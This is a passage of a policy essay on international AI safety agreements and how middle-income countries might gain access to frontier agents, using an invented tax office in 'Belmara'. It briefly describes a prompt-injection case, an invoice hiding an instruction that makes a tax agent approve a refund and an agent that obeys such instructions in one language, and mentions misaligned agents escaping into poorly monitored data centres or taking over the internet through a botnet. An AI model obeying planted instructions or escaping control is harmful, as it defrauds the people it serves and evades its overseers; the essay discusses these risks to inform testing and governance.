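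Officials who now hesitate over every new model could worry less if tests showed which ones were dangerous. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement under which states would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Each state could regulate models without those capabilities as it liked, while the others might need safeguards or, in the worst cases, stricter limits. The argument fits the Commerce Department's retreat in June, when it lifted its controls after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and government testers had examined it.

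Tests can also show that the fear was justified. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows how to reliably control very capable agents, so in some cases there would be no adequate safeguard to test. A precise result is still useful, because the supplier can remove the dangerous function and sell the rest. A provider that hosts the agent can also watch for misuse. These measures work reasonably well against criminals and careless users. They help much less when the supplier fears the customer's government, because testing a model does not reveal how that government intends to use it.

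### From less fear to more access

Developers have already paid for training by the time they release a model, so they would normally sell it to anyone they are not afraid of. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the day after the controls ended. Governments also have reasons to encourage sales. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing AI can win a leading state new markets and diplomatic support.

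However, a techno-nationalist government also has a reason to withhold access that no safety test removes, which is to keep its lead over other countries. The approach that the Carnegie Endowment calls a "strategy of control" would exclude everyone but close allies. CNAS, a Washington think tank, is less restrictive. It recommends that the United States continue to help the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia develop secure data centres, but with safeguards to ensure that the two countries "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". A country could pass every security inspection and still break that condition by building too many data centres.

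Agreed tests would at least make a government's motive for restricting exports easier to see. A government that calls an agent too dangerous to export will need another explanation once its own testers have cleared it. That might embarrass officials into granting a licence, but Britain's experience in June suggests that a country shouldn't count on it. If the government's motive is national advantage, the country seeking the agent needs a promise of access or something to offer in return.

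The fourth premise also needs some defence, even though it looks obvious. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) begins with the obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the instrument in the early 1600s and kept it secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births they might have survived with forceps. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies this important, and they expect advanced AI to be one.

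This is a claim to benefits, which access does not always bring. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for meeting basic human rights. They also want restrictions on uses that threaten those rights, such as surveillance by authoritarian states. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that plans around promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdraws them.

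Technology has some advantages over other kinds of help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to mobile phones, which supported livelihoods, education and public health in poor countries without many of the conditions attached to aid. A country can choose whether to try an agent only if someone will sell it one. Access is probably worth having when the agent does a job the country needs done and the country could cope with losing it.

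### An invented tax office

Agreement on safety might lead to access by four routes: assurance, recognition, exchange and capacity. An invented country, Belmara, makes them easier to compare. It is a middle-income country of 20 million people with no frontier developer. Its tax office wants an agent to compare companies' invoices with their tax returns, write to firms about discrepancies and prepare cases for human inspectors. The best candidate is an American frontier model. The work is in Belmaran, a language few people abroad speak, and the law forbids the office from sending tax records out of the country.

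### Assurance: accepting security conditions

Under assurance, the recipient meets security conditions and receives a licence in return. The supplier usually fears that chips or model weights will end up with somebody else, so the recipient may have to guard the building, vet its staff, record who uses the computers and let inspectors in. O'Keefe also mentions devices built into chips that could block some risky uses, though he considers these more speculative.

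*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the idea to whole states. An international agency would certify each country's rules on frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Access to chips would be the main incentive to join.

Belmara wants to run the agent in a data centre at home because of its law on tax records. It can manage locked doors and background checks, although guards and auditors for a few hundred chips might cost a good part of the budget. Monitoring is harder because an American provider can detect misuse best by reading the agent's instructions, which contain taxpayers' private information. The two sides could settle for records of how much computing each user consumed, which would protect the taxpayers but reassure the provider less.

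The developer would also have to put a copy of its weights in Belmara, and few companies would risk that for a customer of this size. With an open-weight model, the tax office would need only the chips. Officials in Washington could still refuse the licence, for instance because they expected Belmara to pass chips on to China. Better security might change their minds, but not if they wanted fewer chips in the region.

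### Recognition: testing once for many markets

If 20 countries each insist on testing an agent before it goes on sale, its developer has to pay for 20 tests and may well skip the smaller markets. Under a system of recognition, they all accept the result of one test, so a small market costs little extra to enter.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an institution that could support it, an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify states instead of companies or individual AI systems. One of its models is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks whether countries' own authorities oversee aviation properly. The arrangement would work in steps:

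- A group of states agrees on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
- The IAIO examines whether each state's laws and enforcement meet them.
- Certified states ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states, or whose supply chains do.
- They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states.

The last two steps give other countries a reason to join. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in a summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could begin without waiting for others. The standards could require the trade bans, so a member could not quietly keep trading with an uncertified state for commercial advantage. The proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

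A certificate for a state is a sensible basis for recognizing its test results, though it does not itself amount to recognition. A regulator can more easily trust a foreign examination if an outside body has checked the foreign regulator. A state's certificate also lasts longer than a model's, which may be out of date within months. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) makes a similar point about certification in general, recommending that certifiers emphasize criteria of lasting value and regularly change the technical ones.

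They also describe two common ways certification fails. An organisation may earn the certificate without changing much in practice, or it may follow the rules faithfully while the programme still misses its goal. A state could do the first by passing a strong law but hiring nobody to enforce it. The second would happen if every member tested models carefully but the dangerous accidents came from the software around the models.

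Differences between national rules are another difficulty, because one country's certificate may have no obvious counterpart in another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. A quarter of the legal instruments cover a single sector, such as financial supervision or the courts.

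Belmara would benefit if it could rely on, say, a Japanese examination. But to earn a certificate, it would first need a law on frontier AI and a competent regulator, even though it has no frontier developer to regulate, and that could take years. The Japanese examiners would also probably have tested the model in Japanese and English, not a whole agent that reads invoices in Belmaran. A dishonest trader could hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to approve a refund, and the certificate would not show whether the agent would obey it.

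Recognition also only removes a barrier to selling. It doesn't oblige the developer to offer Belmara the agent, charge a price the tax office can afford or keep the service running.

### Exchange: access in return for commitments

Leading states can offer access to AI in exchange for cooperation on safety. A country may ignore common safety rules if it thinks they will hold back its own industry, so Dennis and colleagues suggest giving benefits only to countries that take part. They distinguish three things that leading states could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money earned from AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also treats benefit sharing as an incentive for states with less advanced AI.

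O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan is the most complete version of such a deal. Its name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and preventing non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The shared benefits would compensate countries for keeping the other two commitments. They could include subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to take the lead in saying what they need.

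The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could exclude countries from the deal. A member that broke the rules might lose access to both chips and models. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody has shown that states can verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may be lenient with their own national champions. AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them disrupts more legitimate activity.

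Either side could break the agreement. A country that receives chips and model weights can leave and keep them, so O'Keefe wants benefits that remain safe if a recipient does this. Hosted access meets that requirement because the supplier can end it at once, but the recipient could then lose access if the supplier breaks the agreement. A compromise might combine hosted access to the best agent with an older open-weight model that the country keeps. The supplier would risk less than if it handed over its newest weights, and the recipient would still have a model to use if hosted access ended.

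Funding is also a problem. Dennis and colleagues report that the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Divided among a hundred countries, that would be less than $80,000 each. Rich countries often fail to keep larger promises too. In 2023, only five of 31 exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

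Suppose Belmara promises to regulate its large data centres, prevent the resale of chips and report AI incidents. In return it asks for five years of subsidised access, with reserved capacity and a year's notice before any withdrawal. Because the agent would run abroad, Belmara would have to amend its law on tax records or remove names from the records. The discount should be fairly easy to administer. Dennis and colleagues warn that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to claim a poor country's lower price, but a company can check that a customer is Belmara's tax office.

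The negotiations could fail much earlier, because Belmara isn't racing to build a frontier model and has no plans to. In the race model, a leader gains nothing by rewarding such a country for holding back. Belmara's promises about chips and incidents have some value, but perhaps not enough for the leader to offer five years of access to a frontier agent in return.

### What other countries can offer or withhold

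*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two justifications for benefit sharing. One is fairness: everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should share the benefits. The other is a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, which is, crudely, payment for genetic resources. The fairness argument covers every country, but a deal requires a country to offer something the leading states want.

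Some countries can offer a large market. India has the second-largest total use of Claude, so losing India would matter to a developer. Belmara's market is too small to give it that leverage, but it could buy jointly with other countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool members' resources, acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. A joint buyer could insist that systems work well in Belmaran as part of a contract that also covered ten larger languages. It would first have to persuade its members not to make separate deals.

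Minerals give leverage to fewer countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda mine much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in many electronic components. But an export ban would hurt phone and car makers as well as AI companies, and the mining countries would immediately lose income.

Energy and land give a country leverage while companies are choosing where to build data centres. A country with cheap electricity could ask for part of a new data centre's computing power as a condition of hosting it. Once the company has chosen a site elsewhere, the country has little to bargain with. After construction, a host country could in principle threaten to cut off the electricity, but that would deter future investors.

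A country can gain leverage by withholding data that nobody else has. Indonesia used a similar tactic in 2007, when it stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Four years later, WHO members adopted a framework that asks manufacturers using shared samples to provide benefits in return, such as part of their vaccine supply in a pandemic. Belmara's medical records or recordings of its language might be similarly hard to replace. Ordinary text in Belmaran gives the country less leverage because developers can collect it from the internet.

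Countries have equal votes at the UN, and most of them don't have frontier models. Those countries can use their votes to create panels and discussions, but not to make the United States accept a treaty. China may value their votes more than the United States does, because it wants members and support for WAICO. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the two leading countries strongly influences where the benefits of AI go.

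That rivalry may give these countries their best leverage. In Manila on 16 November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that China had agreed to transfer AI technology and provide more training to Malaysia and other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to El Balad, an Arabic-language news site. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia also wanted closer cooperation with China on safeguards. O'Keefe expects that Chips for Peace would have to compete with Chinese offers with fewer conditions.

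Japan is another alternative. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* describes an agreement between Japan and Cambodia to cooperate on a Khmer language model. At the January 2026 meeting where Japan and ASEAN adopted a joint statement on AI, many countries said they wanted to avoid relying too heavily on foreign systems.

Leading states may also not need other countries' cooperation. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might provide some AI safety alone because it gains enough from standards that protect both its citizens and its technological lead. Other countries would then benefit from the safety but have little to offer in exchange for access. Their cooperation is more valuable when the risk depends on the least careful country, for example if an escaped agent could hide in any poorly monitored data centre.

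### Capacity: learning to judge what is on offer

The remaining route requires less of the leading countries. Importing countries take part in joint tests, learn how to evaluate agents, and then choose better among those they can already get. This requires agreement on testing methods, which has advanced further than agreement on duties. It doesn't depend on easing suppliers' fears, although a competent tester in the recipient country may reassure them.

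*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American safety institutes would also benefit from sharing, because their own capacity is limited. If they shared evaluation methods, research plans, early results and possibly software with the other institutes in the Network, more institutes could contribute to the research instead of repeating it.

Countries outside the Network want this capacity too. At a discussion at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, offered to make his country's National AI Agency a regional host for shared AI testing. According to KT Press, a Rwandan news site, he said that most states could not assess a frontier model and would not be able to for years, and that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial." The agency would help countries across Africa learn to evaluate advanced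 systems independently. The KT Press report mentions no budget, partner countries or starting date, and Rwanda would still need models to test and computers to run them on.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, agreed that African countries should not remain only consumers of AI. He thought each country needed enough technical and institutional capacity to make meaningful choices about the technology used there, but not its own frontier model. Kenya, a member of the Network, has already written fraud tasks for the third joint test and helped analyse the results on hacking, so a Rwandan centre could draw on experience from elsewhere in East Africa.

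The ASEAN AI Safety Network is to have its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) lists its tasks as cooperation on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards. Malaysia has also announced a national safety institute that will test models and try to break their safeguards, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The same announcement names a separate body, AI Malaysia Berhad, as the national AI security institute, so the division of work is somewhat unclear. While these are still plans, the region's clearest record of testing is that of Singapore, whose institute helped run all three of the Network's joint tests. If Singapore shares its methods and staff time, its neighbours won't have to start from nothing.

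Belmara could send two engineers to a centre like this for six months. They would bring 200 old invoices with the names removed, hide false instructions in some of them, and test several open-weight agents on them. They might find that the most capable agent ignores the hidden instructions in English but obeys them in Belmaran, while a slightly weaker one asks a human inspector whenever an invoice looks odd. The office could then choose the second agent and run it at home, so that its tax records never leave the country.

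This plan could fail too. A closed model's developer might refuse to let the engineers test it before release, as happened to Britain with Mythos 5.1. The engineers might also take better-paid jobs abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. And if no available agent passed the test, the tax office would have no agent to use, even though it would know what was wrong with each one.

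## The argument that safety commitments lock in the leaders' advantage

Belmara would have to earn its certificate under standards it probably had no part in writing. Critics suspect that agreements like this mainly protect the countries and companies already ahead. An agreement locks in their advantage if it leaves other developers further behind, or users more dependent on the leaders' permission, than they would be without it. This can happen even if everyone who signs is sincere about safety.

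The critics make four claims, about who writes the tests, what it costs to comply, how fast developers may advance, and whether they may publish their models' weights. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Rule-writing

People can't write a good test for frontier agents without trying it on one, and hardly anyone outside the leading companies and a few government institutes can do that. The group is small even in the United States. The hosts of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed the "monopoly on trust" held by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the small budget, $10 million, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

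Rwanda's prime minister, who has offered to host shared testing for Africa, described the result as a conversation in two rooms, KT Press reported. Leading companies discuss standards in one room, and rival governments negotiate in the other. Most countries that will depend on the agents are in neither, so they have little say in which dangers are treated as important. A tester in California will naturally ask whether an agent can help someone design a pathogen, while a tester in Nairobi may care more about whether it can persuade people to hand over the money in their phone accounts.

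The objections to this argument are mostly right. Tests are hard to write, and a vote doesn't improve a bad one. A test of whether a model helps with pathogens protects Kenyans as much as Californians, and the companies most likely to fail it are American. But somebody still has to decide which score is too high and who then loses access, and in June American officials made that decision by nationality. Writing the tests gives a country only a modest advantage until it also controls how the results are used.

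Outside testers would help if they were independent. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Aditya Sinha, an Indian policy writer, objects in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that bank examiners work for the regulator, not the bank. An evaluator is in a weaker position when the company has invited and contracted it and can redact parts of its report. Sinha also repeats David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

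### Compliance

If a safety assessment costs $5 million per model no matter who builds it, one assessment would equal 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million.

The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, gives some idea of how such costs work in practice. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that one week after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

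Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier. Amodei means it for frontier AI, so it presumably wouldn't apply to a start-up in Kampala that adapts an open-weight model to Luganda.

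But an exemption ends when a firm grows enough to threaten the leaders. Sinha argues that a rule requiring a certificate for every model above a certain capability "freezes the rank order at the moment of adoption". That seems too strong, because a rich follower can buy the certificate too, but it describes a poor follower's position fairly well. Governments also get no exemption. Hiring a regulator who can examine a frontier agent costs about as much in Belmara as in Belgium, and Belmara has less money and no frontier developer to tax.

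Sinha relates this to the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and runs it for its benefit. But he thinks the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March doesn't fit that argument, because companies don't usually capture an authority that is punishing them. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president in August to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, saying it would entrench the top three laboratories. If his account is right, some of the loudest warnings about lock-in come from companies that could easily afford to comply.

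### Pace

In his first essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next ones. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe. Companies in democracies would agree on limits among themselves, and their governments would then try to coordinate with China. *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026) lists the possible agreements with China, from a ban on certain dangerous uses to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a broad slowdown would be much harder to agree on, because each side would gain so much by cheating.

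The Irish Times also quotes him as saying that any global decision on pace should be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted this lead to be "as large as possible". To that end, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

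On the same day, the leaders of the BRICS countries unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). In its passage on AI, quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access* (2026), they called for cooperation in "enhancing accessibility of AI resources while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". The passage does not mention speed. Elsewhere, the leaders promised to work towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem".

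Both texts support safety, but Amodei wanted more time and the BRICS leaders wanted more access. Whether a slowdown harms the followers depends on who slows down. For example, a leader could be eight months ahead, with progress measured in months of work at today's speed.

| During one year | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 8 |
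| Only the leader halves its speed | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Both halve their speed | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Chip controls halve the follower's speed alone | 12 | 6 | 14 |

If only the leader slows down, the follower benefits. The ranking freezes only if the follower slows down too, whether by agreement or for lack of chips. Amodei's plan combines restraint at home with chip controls abroad, so it would fall roughly in the third row. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts a limit on the restraint, since American companies could safely delay for no longer than their lead, and that he thinks the controls could widen that lead over three to five years.

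Unsurprisingly, China objected. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's computing power. Sinha makes a similar point using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one case has the leader pause and the follower sprint to overtake it. According to Sinha, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. However, a real follower cannot sprint very far without chips, so the model may understate the effect of chip controls.

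The main defence of the plan is that somebody will lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". To demonstrate it, Amodei would need to say which capabilities matter, how large and how long a lead in them must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.

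The contest with China may also hurt countries that are not part of it. Sinha writes that every instrument in the essay for slowing China "also slows anyone else", including India. A simple ban on sales to China does not slow other countries, but measures against smuggling and remote rental can. The November rule, for example, required suppliers to get licences for chips going to Brazil and Malaysia.

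### Open weights

If governments limited the release of model weights for safety reasons, they would remove the one form of access that a supplier cannot withdraw.

Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier for this to matter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. A tax office that can afford the chips to run its own model may therefore have roughly what a customer in California had half a year earlier. Many people use open-weight models. Kumari cites a Fortune report that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face the year before, more than American ones.

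A rule can restrict open-weight models without mentioning them. If a law required every developer to watch for misuse and withdraw any model that turned out to be dangerous, a developer that had published its weights could do neither. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would mainly hurt open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, rejects the accusation. The effect LeCun describes is possible whatever Amodei's motives are.

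The case for limits is also strong, and it rests partly on the interests of poorer countries. Attackers can use open models too, after the same lag as everyone else. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right and the lag on cybersecurity tasks stays the same, anyone could download a model that capable 10 to 19 months after his essay. By then a large American bank would probably have used the hosted version to repair its systems, but a provincial hospital in Belmara with old software and one technician would not have. An attacker could also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

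Defenders of open release reply that the hospital needs a capable agent to find its own weaknesses, and may not be able to get one otherwise. Limits in one country would also do little while developers elsewhere keep publishing models. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also find the flaws that led to the June order. So an American limit would mostly deprive people of American models, and an effective limit would need China's consent. China has little reason to consent while open models are its main offer to developing countries.

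A delay seems better than a ban. Developers could hold back the weights of a model that fails a hacking test for, say, six months, and in the meantime give hospitals and power companies in poorer countries hosted access and help with repairs. They would then publish the weights unless tests still showed an unusual danger. A real drawback is that the lag would grow by up to six months for the affected models. The delay would also be pointless if nobody paid for the repairs.

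### The opposite prediction

Supporters of a slowdown expect safety commitments to help followers catch up with the leaders rather than lock in the leaders' advantage, and they think followers have more to fear from a race without commitments.

Whether a slowdown would stop other countries from catching up is the simpler half of this argument. Some American opponents of a slowdown dislike it because they expect it to help China catch up, as the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes plain. The same plan can hardly both help China catch up and hold it back. Which it would do depends mostly on the chip controls, and NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite them.

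The other half concerns accidents. In June, foreign users lost access for 18 days because of one report of a faulty safeguard. If an agent shut down a power grid, a government might well close off its best models for years, probably starting with foreigners. Countries without their own developers would lose the most. On this view, even a somewhat unfair agreement is better for Belmara than the closures that would follow a disaster. But no one has yet seen such a disaster or the response to it, and the June order shows that a government may cut off foreigners over something quite minor.

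Four kinds of data would help decide between the two predictions:

- The lag of open-weight models before and after a slowdown. A shorter lag would support catching up, and a longer one would support lock-in.
- The number of developers within six months of the frontier, and how many of them are outside the United States and China.
- The delay between a model's release at home and its release in other countries, with the reasons for it.
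- The length of each cut-off and what caused it. If long ones follow serious accidents, prevention protects access. If they follow trade disputes, it doesn't.

The lag is the most useful of these and the easiest to misread. During a slowdown, companies might go on improving models they use only internally. Open models would then seem to catch up with the products on sale while falling further behind the internal models. Embedded evaluators could report the difference. Chip controls may also change at the same time as the pace of development, so comparing Chinese developers with French or Korean ones, who can buy the chips, would help separate the two effects. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can really measure the frontier, and if he is right, nobody could enforce a limit on it either.

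### Who holds which view

American officials mostly worry that a slowdown would lose the United States its lead rather than preserve it. President Trump called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KNBA reports. He agrees with Amodei that China should be kept behind, but has been willing to sell it H200 chips. Sacks thinks legal liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful. Sinha replies that liability applies only after harm has been done, and that customers' choices would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack because the victims were not OpenAI's customers.

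In China, the foreign ministry's spokesman complained of "fearmongering" but called on all parties to work together. Global Times, the state newspaper, more harshly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. A senior Chinese security official also warned about AI that week, mostly about what countries with an advantage in it might do to others. Chinese officials therefore accept that the technology is dangerous but reject the idea that an American lead makes it safer.

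Indian opinion is mixed. Narendra Modi told the BRICS summit that developing countries must become "rule-shapers" instead of "rule-takers", according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), though he was speaking of world institutions in general. The leaders there praised both India's AI summit and China's AI conference in Shanghai, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). Their praise for both suggests that India does not want to choose a side. Sinha takes the risks seriously but distrusts the remedy, while The Indian Express has called for international standards.

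African leaders have been more favourable to oversight than one might expect from the lock-in argument. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, backed Amodei's call for outside checks on AI companies and said that people should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly. Rwanda's prime minister called pacing "the right instinct" but objected that a pace set by a few companies and countries was "not a pace the world has agreed to".

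The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. As Sinha points out, none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsements required nothing of them. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf also wants regulation, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei concedes part of the difficulty in his second essay, where he writes that a company can pull its competitors towards safer practices more easily when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

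### Five features of an agreement

The most advanced developers should face at least the same inspections as everybody else, including for models they use only internally. The usual warning is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which sets different rules for two classes of state. Identical duties would also be unfair, because the fixed costs of compliance are a greater burden for smaller developers. A sensible rule would give developers more duties as their models become more capable, and would not relax those duties for allies of the country that wrote it.

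An agreement that lets a supplier end access at will gives a ministry little more than it has now. Belmara might ask for a year's notice and an older set of weights. An agreement could also define in advance which emergencies justify a faster cut-off, and require someone other than the supplier's government to confirm them. Outside confirmation is the term Washington would be least likely to accept, since it imposed and lifted the June controls on its own authority.

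If each country pays for its own regulator and testers, poor countries will have a right to take part that they cannot afford to use. Leading developers could pay a levy in proportion to revenue into a common fund. At first, a fixed formula matters more than the amount, because a donor that decides every year whether to pay will have a good deal of influence over the tests.

If each country had one vote on safety standards, most of the power would go to governments that have never examined a frontier model, and the leading countries would leave. Weighting votes by computing power would give the United States and China control. Members could instead require two majorities, one among countries with frontier developers and one among the rest. Each group would then have a veto, but decisions would be slow. Engineers could still settle technical details, such as how many times to run a test, without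 a vote.

Limits on speed, chips and open weights should end after, say, two years unless both majorities renew them. A leader would then have to show that the danger still exists to keep the limits. Promises of access should not expire on the same day. Otherwise Belmara could give up its right to publish a model for two years, then lose its tax office's agent just as the limits end.

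## What earlier exchanges of restraint for technology produced

Belmara's bargain has precedents in at least three other fields, where countries accepted limits or shared something valuable in return for technology. The ozone agreement worked best, since almost every country stopped making the most harmful chemicals and the poorer ones got money and equipment to replace them. States that gave up nuclear weapons received some civilian technology, but their suppliers kept tightening the terms. The scheme to supply Covid vaccines to poor countries delivered less than half of its target in 2021.

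### Reactors for states that gave up the bomb

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened four years later. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, describes its purpose as reducing the incentives to seek nuclear weapons. Its tasks were to check that nobody diverted civilian material to weapons and to help members use nuclear technology.

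The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 turned this idea into a bargain. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, and every other state that joined promised not to acquire any. In return, Article IV confirmed every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The article set no amount or deadline and did not specify who would pay.

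The shared stock of uranium never became important. Most help came through bilateral deals, and governments signed more than 2,000 of them on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. The IAEA's own technical cooperation is much smaller. In the early 2020s, the target for voluntary contributions to its main fund was roughly €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, mostly for work such as cancer treatment, pest control and radiation safety. An equal split would give each about €600,000, less than the price of one modern radiotherapy machine.

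Governments chose which countries to help largely for strategic reasons. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed the 2,000 agreements and found very little sign that suppliers acted out of concern for non-proliferation. They mainly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that kept its side of the treaty but had no strategic value could therefore expect little help beyond the IAEA's programme.

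The restraint side of the bargain went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because many of the countries that held back also had American or Soviet protection.

The most explicit exchange of restraint for reactors failed. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its production of plutonium. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and to supply heavy fuel oil until the first was ready. The freeze held for eight years. An international consortium started building a reactor in 2002 but stopped the next year, after Washington accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Neither reactor was finished, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

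### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that civilian nuclear help made weapons more likely. If so, a supplier that kept its promise to help weakened the restraint it wanted in return. Using the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries with more peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

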